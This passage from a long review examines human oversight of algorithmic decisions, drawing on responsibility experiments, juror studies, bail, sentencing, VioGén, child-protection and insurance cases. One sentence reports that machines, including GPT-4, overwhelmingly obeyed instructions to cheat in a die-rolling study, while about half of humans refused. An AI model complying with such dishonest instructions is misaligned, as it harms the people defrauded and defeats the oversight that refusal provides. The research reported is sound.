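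In other ways, professionals at work have advantages. A doctor who hears a doubtful heart sound can examine the patient, order an ultrasound or ask a colleague. Schlicker and colleagues' participants could do none of these things. The doctor may also have used the same system for years and learned where it fails. She may take more care because a patient could die, although an experiment without patients can't measure how much difference this makes. The insurer's doctor has fewer of these advantages than most because, much like a laboratory volunteer, she works alone from a summary with two buttons and never meets the patient.

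Laboratory participants also don't risk their careers by disagreeing with a program. No manager reverses their overrides or counts them in an annual review, and no queue builds up while they think. Researchers can observe these pressures in court records, which show judges departing from risk scores in real cases. But nobody planted the errors in those cases, so it is much harder to tell which overrides were right.

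## Experiments and surveys on who feels responsible and who is blamed

A doctor who wrongly overrides a program may feel responsible for the result, and the patient, her employer or a jury may blame her for it. Psychologists have studied how responsible people feel when a system they supervise fails, and legal scholars have asked members of the public to judge such people as jurors would.

### Feeling responsible for a crash

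Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound told the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one of the actions. On the first nine drone flights, they could always select the correct action. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have a failure to judge. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

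Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those in every other group. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well, but they decided faster and more accurately. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in responsibility, accuracy or speed.

The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, since the first group could select only the correct action on those nine flights. More surprisingly, cutting six actions to two did not help. The AI removed the most unsuitable actions first, so it probably took away options that participants would have avoided anyway and left the most tempting mistake.

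Faas and colleagues see a trade-off in restricting the overseer's choices, which can make the system safer but can also undermine the responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. They suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. But accuracy improved only when participants had no choice left, and Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require a person in such a process.

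If the insurer's screen let its doctor only sign refusals, she might similarly stop thinking of the refusals as hers, and she might not think of them as anyone else's either. Participants with only one available action did not hold the drone's developer more responsible than the other groups did. The paper's results include a difference in how responsible participants held the AI itself, although there is none in its abstract. Participants were not asked about the organisation that deployed the drone, which would correspond to the insurer.

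People can feel responsible for an outcome without being responsible for it, as participants did when the drone crashed on the tenth flight. Nobody could have prevented that crash. Participants with six actions felt more responsible than participants with one, even though they had no more power over the outcome. This is understandable, because their choices had mattered on the nine earlier flights, but they were wrong if they thought a better choice would have saved the drone.

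Faas and colleagues think their results support the view that pseudo-options do not create responsibility. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone. But the tenth flight suggests that pseudo-options can create the *feeling* of responsibility. An insurer could give its doctor several buttons, quietly reverse her overrides and find that she still felt responsible for the refusals. So the insurer can't check whether she has control by asking how responsible she feels.

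### Jurors and the doctor who disagrees

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A program advised either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient suffered harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, and the researchers analysed 1,356 responses.

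Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The table gives the average ratings from both studies. Higher ratings mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

| Program advised | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
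|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Higher dose | Higher dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Higher dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | Higher dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, among doctors who gave the same dose, agreeing with the program raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points. American participants therefore cared more about whether the doctor followed the program than about whether she followed normal practice. Some legal scholars had expected the opposite, because malpractice law favours standard care.

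By 2023 the effect of agreement among Americans had fallen to 0.42 points. The second study worded its question slightly differently, so part of the drop may be due to the wording rather than a change in attitudes to AI. Among German adults, agreement added 0.30 points for a doctor who gave the standard dose and 0.07 points for one who gave the higher dose.

German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 physicians at four German university hospitals. These physicians rated a doctor who followed the program at about 6 out of 7, whichever dose it advised. They gave 5.79 to a doctor who rejected the higher dose and 5.31 to one who rejected the standard dose. Physicians assessing a colleague's conduct may therefore give a program's advice at least as much weight as lay jurors do.

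A research team led by Michael Bernstein asked more than 1,300 people for verdicts on a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one of the two cases, the abnormality was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), about 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. The share was half when an AI program had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the program had found it.

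The researchers also told some participants how often the program was wrong when it reported a scan as normal. When both the program and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, only a third of these participants sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn it makes mistakes.

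Participants may also have had a good reason to be harsher when the program found the bleeding. Its warning gave the radiologist evidence she would otherwise have lacked, which matters to the knowledge condition. But the strength of that evidence depends on how often the program raises false alarms. Suppose it reads 1,000 scans, of which 20 show bleeding, and flags 18 of those along with 98 normal ones. Only 18 of its 116 warnings are correct, so a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right, although a jury sees only the warning she was wrong to dismiss.

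### What a reviewer risks by disagreeing

These verdicts could give a doctor a reason to follow advice that she thinks is wrong. Suppose she must choose between two treatments, and the wrong one always leads to the same harm and a lawsuit. Suppose also that she loses 75 per cent of these lawsuits if she overrode the program and 50 per cent if she followed it, roughly as in Bernstein's experiment.

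If she is 55 per cent sure that the program is wrong, her risk of losing in court is 34 per cent if she overrides it (0.45 × 0.75) and about 28 per cent if she follows it (0.55 × 0.50). She therefore lowers her legal risk by following the program, even though that treatment is more likely to harm the patient. Overriding becomes safer for her only when she is more than 60 per cent sure, whereas the patient would want her to override at anything above 50 per cent.

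She also has a reason to keep her doubts to herself. A jury would probably be less forgiving if it found a note in which she said the program was wrong and then signed her agreement with it. But on Baum, Mantel and colleagues' account, she should write this kind of note.

A radiologist who accepts an AI's false alarm may cause anxiety and unnecessary tests, but she is less likely to be sued than one who misses a bleed. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's coauthors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists therefore have an incentive not to disagree with AI. This leads to needless follow-up for patients and higher healthcare costs for everyone.

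The insurer's doctor, by contrast, sees only recommendations to refuse. If she wrongly overrides one, the insurer pays for a treatment outside the policy, and no patient will sue her. If she signs a wrong refusal, the program's agreement may protect her a little, but half of Bernstein's participants still sided against a radiologist who had made the same mistake as the program. Her strongest reasons to agree with the program would come from her employer. The jury results would apply to her more directly if the program recommended paying and she refused.

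*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, found that 21 said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Twenty said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Only four agreed that they checked a scan less thoroughly when the AI had reported it as normal. But people are poor judges of their own attention, and the eye-tracking study of mammography found that radiologists looked less at cancers the AI had not marked.

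The rules of a hospital in Shenzhen create a similar incentive. According to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, a clinician there who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share the liability. An unsure clinician therefore has a reason to agree with the AI, because they might then share the blame for a mistake rather than bear it alone. The rules also make clinicians liable if they skip a mandatory check, which gives them at least some reason to examine a recommendation before agreeing with it.

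Having the radiologist read the scan before she sees the program's answer can reduce the penalty for disagreeing with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by Bernstein's team, presented the brain-bleed case to 282 people. In both versions, the program flagged the bleeding and the radiologist reported none. When she had read the scan only once, with the program's answer, 75 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 53 per cent when she had read it first without the program and then again with it.

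Participants seem to have counted the radiologist's extra reading as care, even though she was wrong both times. Kiener's emphasis on precautions supports their judgment, provided the precaution is useful. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart sounds, judging before seeing the program's assessment did not help doctors avoid being misled by a failing program. Double reading might therefore protect a hospital's radiologists in court without making patients safer.

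### Sharing blame with a machine

Bernstein's participants could blame only the radiologist. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020), participants could divide blame between a human and a machine. They read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale. When a driver was a machine, they rated either the car or the company that made it.

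In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian. Participants then blamed the backup far more than the main driver, whether the backup was a person or a machine. In other versions, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. In the first two studies, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The gap was smaller in later studies with other cases, and under 3 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

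A human in the car also made people more lenient towards the machine. In the second study, participants gave a fully automated car, or its maker, an average of 76 points for hitting the pedestrian, but 60 when the car made the same mistake and a human backup failed to intervene. An earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), reports that participants thought the humans and machines were equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine for being a worse driver.

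If Zimmerman is right that someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, the participants should not have assigned less blame for the machine's failure because the human also failed. One could reply in their defense that a company takes less risk when it provides a backup, but that is a good excuse only if the backup can do the job.

Drivers often can't correct a partially automated car when it fails. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested 32 people in a simulator with a car that steered and controlled its own speed. Half of them had been given the information that a real car's manual would contain. When the system reached its limits in a bend, all 32 drifted into the oncoming lane. In a second test, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator.

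Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, that participants mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. By blaming drivers in this way, the public helps to create a moral crumple zone.

Organisations can benefit from involving a human in AI decisions. In Choi, Kim and colleagues' *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), people held a hospital more responsible for harm that involved AI than for harm that involved only a physician, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker when a physician had worked interactively with the AI. A hospital could therefore reduce complaints by giving its physicians a real part in decisions, but if patients can't tell a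 real part from a nominal one, it could get the same benefit from a nominal one with less effort.

### Handing the task to a machine

The people who set up a system may also behave differently because a machine will carry out their wishes. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Participants earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying.

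About 95 per cent of participants reported their rolls honestly when they did it themselves. Others had a machine report for them. When they had to specify what it should report for each roll, about 75 per cent told it to be honest. When they trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports, about half chose the honest set. When they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

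The last figure slightly exaggerates the dishonesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and someone who turned it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the differences remained when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers. The stakes were only a few cents, though, and people may be more careful when their choices could hurt a patient.

The participants who used the dial resemble the insurer's managers more than its doctor. Few managers would write a rule to refuse operations that a policy covers, but they might find it easier to tell a provider that the program should "reduce unnecessary spending" and leave the details to the software. They may also expect less punishment for this. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022, *Hiding Behind Machines*), decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to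 machines than to other people.

When participants in another of Köbis and colleagues' studies wrote their instructions in plain language, they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people to. The machines, which included GPT-4, overwhelmingly obeyed instructions to cheat fully, while about half of the people refused, even though obeying would have earned them more. So a doctor who is free to refuse to sign may protect patients from dishonest managers as well as from faulty software, but only if she can see what the managers asked for. She could not learn that from a list of individual recommendations.

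### Whom clinicians expect to answer

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41 per cent of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The paper presents these as competing answers, but a respondent could expect to be held responsible and still think it unfair.

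In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a faulty AI recommendation. One psychiatrist imagined a colleague who trusted a program and whose patient then died by suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know," because the doctor is supposed to be overseeing the system. This argument appeals to role responsibility, and it is weak if the employer gave the psychiatrist no time to assess the patient.

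### Should ordinary blame change the theory?

People's judgements in these experiments partly match the philosophical conditions for responsibility. When only one driver makes a mistake, people blame that driver. They judge a radiologist more leniently when they learn how often the program errs, which affects what she could have known. But they also blame drivers even when they accept that the drivers were less able to avoid a crash, and they blame a machine less when a human also makes a mistake.

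Some philosophers think responsibility depends on our practices of holding people responsible. If so, persistent patterns of blame might be evidence that the control condition is too strict. But those practices also include accepting excuses, and a pattern of blame that changes when people learn an error rate may only reflect that they didn't know it before.

Beckers and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because their participants already knew about the driver's difficulty. They may have been blaming him for an earlier choice, such as relying on a system he could not supervise properly. If so, the theory can already explain their judgement by the same tracing principle that makes a drunk driver responsible. But if they blamed him for failing to do something they knew he could not do, it is hard to see why a theory of fair blame should accommodate that judgement.

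The experiments are more relevant to the first premise of the argument that connected blame with the design of the doctor's job. The premise is that people will hold the signer responsible when a signed decision does wrongful harm. The studies of drivers and radiologists make this more plausible, although none of them tested an insurer's doctor. They also suggest that the insurer can't protect her from blame just by publishing her workload, because patients might understand that she had two minutes for each file and still blame her for the refusal.

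## Data from deployed systems: what reviewers do with recommendations

Organisations that use AI recommendations can easily measure the override rate, which is the share of recommendations their reviewers depart from. People often cite it as evidence that human oversight does or doesn't work.

How often reviewers override recommendations is poor evidence of how well they review them. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 warnings that prescribing software had shown to doctors. The doctors overrode 77 per cent of the warnings about allergies and 78 per cent of those about kidney function. In a sample of these overrides, the researchers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. The warnings came from simple rules, not AI, but override rates could be misleading in the same way for any kind of recommendation.

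### What to compare

Suppose four doctors each review 1,000 refusals. Two work with an accurate program and two with an inaccurate one.

| Doctor | Wrong refusals before review | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, accurate program | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Inattentive, inaccurate program | 100 | 10 | 1 | 108 |
| Good judgement, inaccurate program | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
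| Biased, accurate program | 10 | 100 | 1 | 108 |

The first two doctors each override 1 per cent of refusals, and the last two each override 10 per cent. To tell the doctors in each pair apart, the insurer needs to know which refusals were wrong, including those that nobody overrode. It could give a random sample of full files to another doctor who sees neither the program's recommendation nor the original doctor's decision. It could then count the errors with and without the original doctor's review.

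A doctor may also override many refusals because she is generous rather than good at spotting mistakes. To tell which, the insurer could have the program approve the same number of extra requests, choosing the refusals with the lowest confidence scores. Her judgement adds something only if her approvals reverse more wrongful refusals than the program's do.

### Bail judges and the same release rate

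Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made this kind of comparison for judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. A program scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020.

The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The researchers compared each judge with the program at that judge's release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the program had released the 80 it rated safest.

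Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. What defendants did after lenient judges released them is therefore some evidence of what those detained by strict judges would have done. The researchers used this evidence to estimate the missing outcomes, and several methods gave similar results.

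On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the program would have done alone, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The best judges overrode the program about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. The two groups had also spent a similar number of years on the bench, so the court could not have identified the best judges by override rate or experience. The best judges were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

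The groups differed in how they used information the program did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

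All these judges had the authority to override. They also had much the same information, because they usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. If the weaker judges lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, it was because they didn't understand which facts mattered. Even with fuller reports, most of the judges could still make worse decisions than the program.

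### When agreement is not influence

A reviewer who agrees with a recommendation may have reached the same view independently. Researchers can test this by withholding the recommendation in some cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues did so in a Wisconsin county for *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Their analysis covered 1,891 cases, and the judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a random subset of them. This score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new crime.

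*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges who received the assessment's recommendations in a trial followed them 70 per cent of the time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises the trial as finding little overall effect on judges' decisions or on how the arrested people behaved. If the score changed few decisions, most of the decisions that matched its recommendations would have been the same without it.

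In a later analysis of the Wisconsin data, Imai and other colleagues found that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. They also found that replacing the judge with the score would have made those decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite for most of the judges they studied, so neither result justifies a general rule about whether judges should defer.

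A recommendation can influence judges who usually reject it, as happened in Kentucky. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the state has scored defendants before trial since 1976 and later began recommending decisions to judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overruled the default recommendation about two-thirds of the time. But the economist Alex Albright, who compared cases with and without a recommendation between 2011 and 2013, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

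Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the program recommended release. This fits the jury experiments, in which people were often more forgiving of doctors who had followed a program's advice. If so, a recommendation can change a decision even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

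*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), summarizing earlier research, reports that Kentucky's judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The reform increased racial disparities in release without increasing the total number of people released.

Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual behaviour, and the number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little. The judges were more accountable to voters during the campaign, but they could probably guess what voters wanted, and Lerner and Tetlock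 would not expect accountability to improve thinking in that case.

### Departures that serve another purpose

Bail law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied gives judges a narrow aim, so it is fairly clear what counts as a mistake. This is less clear in sentencing, which has several aims. In 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no record of violence. The state set the cut-off to identify the quarter with the lowest risk and recommended an alternative for them, such as probation or a shorter jail term.

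*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of the risk score's recommendations to keep people out of jail or prison. The score still affected sentences, since people who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who just missed it. But the paper found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time.

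Judges' leniency towards young offenders is part of the explanation. Youth counted in the score as a strong sign of future crime, while judges traditionally regard young people as less culpable. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the score, the increase was 15 points.

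These departures look like errors if the only aim is to prevent crime. But a defendant's immaturity may be a good reason for a shorter sentence, even if it makes him more likely to reoffend. In Veluwenkamp's terms, the judges may have been responding to a normative reason that the score did not include. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened the sentences of young people. Which result is better depends on how much each aim matters.

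Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. An official who defends discretion because it protected young defendants must also explain how the courts will prevent this racial disparity.

The same difficulty arises in other fields. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* points out that much research on reliance assumes there is a correct answer to compare with, but selective college admissions may not have one. The insurer's plain exclusions have correct answers, but requests for treatments with a modest chance of benefit and serious side effects may not. For those requests, the insurer would have to assess the doctor's reasons instead of counting her errors.

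### Spanish police and VioGén

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a woman will attack her again. Officers answer a fixed set of questions, and the software assigns a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman gets. According to a New York Times report republished in The Star as *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), police accepted the software's risk level about 95 per cent of the time.

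The figure may be old, because Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the same percentage from a work published in 2014. Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, concludes that officers were delegating their agency to the system.

That conclusion may be right, but the percentage doesn't establish it. Under the earlier rules, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, according to a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. Officers who thought a level was too high had to leave it unchanged, so the 95 per cent includes some cases in which they disagreed but had no choice.

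Officers also influence the result before they see it, because they fill in the form. If an officer investigates a threat thoroughly and answers "yes" where a hurried colleague would have put "not known", the software may assign a higher level without any override. An auditor who looked only at overrides would miss both this contribution and the harm done by an officer who asked too few questions.

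The current version, VioGén 2, has been in use since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). It no longer has a "no risk" level. The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025, lists four levels: low, medium, high and extreme. Police can still raise the level if they have evidence that the form does not capture, but the instruction does not give them the power to lower it. Officers should also check their answers against several sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents.

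This lets the officer protect a woman whose risk the software has underestimated, but she can't move a patrol away from a woman whose risk it has overestimated. The restriction is reasonable if an overlooked attack is much worse than a wasted patrol, but it may leave police with fewer patrols for women in greater danger.

Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that Spanish officials follow algorithms because they fear blame. He says an official who departs from the software's recommendation has to justify it and takes the blame alone if things go wrong. One of his examples is an abuser who attacks again after an official has lowered the alert level. His argument explains less about VioGén than this example suggests, because police can raise the level but can't lower it. Fear of blame should lead them to raise it, since an unnecessary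 patrol is less likely to damage an officer's career than a murder.

Workload may be a better explanation. Each level requires the police to provide certain protective measures immediately, so an officer who raises the level creates work for herself or her colleagues. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when they have more work.

The Times found that some women whom the software had rated at no risk or low risk were later abused again, and that dozens were murdered. Some of these deaths may have resulted from errors that an attentive officer could have caught. But Spain had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, about 85 per cent of them at the lower risk levels. With so many cases at those levels, even an accurate system would give a low rating to some women who were later attacked.

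A better test would compare later violence among women whose risk level the police raised with violence among similar women whose level they did not change. The results would still be hard to interpret, because if a woman is safe after an officer raises her level, the officer may have been wrong about the danger, or the extra patrols may have worked. Outsiders can seldom attempt this comparison. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the interior ministry has rarely given academics access to the data, and that nobody has independently audited the algorithm.

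### Child-protection screeners and faulty scores

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, when someone phones to report that a child may be in danger, staff there have used a program that scores the case from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A screener then decides whether to send an investigator.

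For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that screeners changed their decisions in response to the program but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval.

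Laboratory researchers plant errors to test whether people notice them, but these screeners were doing their ordinary jobs and nobody had warned them. The result is better evidence of attention than any override rate because it compares how the same staff responded to right and wrong scores. The screeners could still have followed most of the wrong scores. For example, they would have shown sensitivity to errors if they had followed 80 per cent of correct scores and 60 per cent of wrong ones.

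The screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could still learn the facts when the program's inputs were faulty. They might have been much worse at noticing a fault that also affected those records, or a bias they shared with the program.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed screeners. If the program had decided alone, it would have sent investigators to Black children's families at a rate 20 percentage points higher than to white children's. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Screeners said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the program's limitations. The main finding held when the researchers repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county.

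So discretion reduced a racial disparity in Allegheny County and increased one in Kentucky. The smaller gap in Allegheny County does not prove that the screeners made better decisions, since they might have left some children in danger. Cheng and colleagues' findings on accuracy were mixed. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because the program predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. They are more likely to remove a child if they investigate, and a child can suffer serious harm without anyone reporting it.

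### Medicine and lending

In 2025 Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported on the use of AI in ordinary practice among 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme. Radiologists could choose to use an AI tool that marked some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist dismissed a scan the tool had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when screening with the tool, compared with 5.7 without it.

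The program raised this alert in about 4,000 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in roughly a quarter of them, which led to 204 diagnoses of cancer. They also sent about 8,000 scans that the program had marked as normal to a panel for further discussion, which led to 20 diagnoses. The alerts therefore led to a diagnosis much more often than the radiologists' doubts did.

The study could not yet show whether radiologists were right to reject the other three-quarters of the alerts, because it did not have data on how many of those women later developed cancer. It was also not randomised, so some of the difference in detection may be due to which radiologists used the program and when.

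Other medical evidence concerns written guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies. In one, of patients with atrial fibrillation (a heart rhythm disorder), differences between patients did not justify most of their doctors' departures from the guidelines. In the other, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Perhaps doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, but they might also be overconfident about their own cases.

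There seems to be no public study from 2025 or 2026 that compares reviewers' overrides of an AI system with the correct decisions in prior authorisation, the work that the insurer's doctor does. Lawsuits and press reports about mass refusals don't provide this comparison, and appeals are a poor substitute for it. According to the health policy organisation KFF, people in America's private Medicare plans appealed about 12 per cent of refusals in 2023, and the plans wholly or partly reversed about 82 per cent of those, or just under a tenth of all refusals. Nobody knows how many of the other refusals were wrong, and the reversal rate may not apply to them because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

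There also seems to be no comparable recent study of loan officers reviewing a deployed AI system's recommendations. The closest evidence is an older trial of ordinary credit scores. Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar (2013) randomly varied whether a Colombian bank's loan committees received a score for small-business applicants. The scores made the committees more productive and lending more profitable. Committees also worked harder when they had no score yet but expected one later, which suggests that they used their own information more carefully when a score might soon contradict them.

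A hiring study cited by Angelova and colleagues found that managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees. A bank can't assume that its loan officers' overrides would also lead to worse results, but it could track the loans they approved against the program's advice and compare them with the loans the program would have approved next.

### Why some professionals catch errors

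Laboratory experiments can make reviewers look either too deferential or hardly influenced at all. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. *Man and machine* describes an experiment on predicting reoffending in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing a program's advice. Reviewers in real workplaces vary just as much. Spanish police rarely change a score, while Kentucky judges usually rejected a recommendation.

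In the clearest field cases where reviewers did better than either picture suggests, they had relevant information that the program lacked or had processed wrongly. The Allegheny screeners had the call and the records, and the best bail judges made good use of facts about health and money. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a program's predictions improved radiologists' decisions only when the radiologists also received information about the patient's circumstances. In many laboratory studies, participants had only the image and the advice.

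Reviewers also needed discretion to act on what they knew. The screeners could reject a faulty score, although they sometimes had to persuade a supervisor. The weaker bail judges had at least as much discretion, but their overrides made decisions worse. Reviewers need authority to override in order to correct errors, but that authority does not make them better at recognising errors.

The evidence about time is weaker. The best and worst bail judges worked under the same time pressure, so time can't explain the difference between them, and none of these studies varied how much time reviewers had. Time probably matters most when a reviewer needs it to get information the program hasn't shown her. The bail judges could read a short report quickly, whereas the insurer's doctor would need ten minutes to open a file and find the surgeon's letter.

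The insurer's doctor has the same authority as the screeners, but she lacks a separate source of evidence because her summary comes from the same program that recommends refusal. The insurer could give her a list of documents taken directly from the hospital's records, which would show her that a letter existed even when the program had missed it. To find out whether this helped, the insurer could give the list to a randomly chosen half of its doctors and have someone else check a sample of both groups' decisions against the full files.

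## Inquiries and case reports: where a human was present and accountability failed

Inquiries and lawsuits make organisations hand over internal documents and officials answer questions, so they sometimes reveal what override rates can't, such as who set a reviewer's quota or what her managers knew about the software. Some of the best-documented failures come from health insurance, public benefits and the testing of self-driving cars.

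### Cigna's batch refusals

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors had signed the refusal letter. ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that she had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

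Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepted the test or treatment. The software sent mismatched claims to the medical directors, who refused them in batches without seeing any patient records, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals. Company documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

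At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If each had taken ten minutes, as reviewing a full file does at our invented insurer, Cigna would have needed about 150 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

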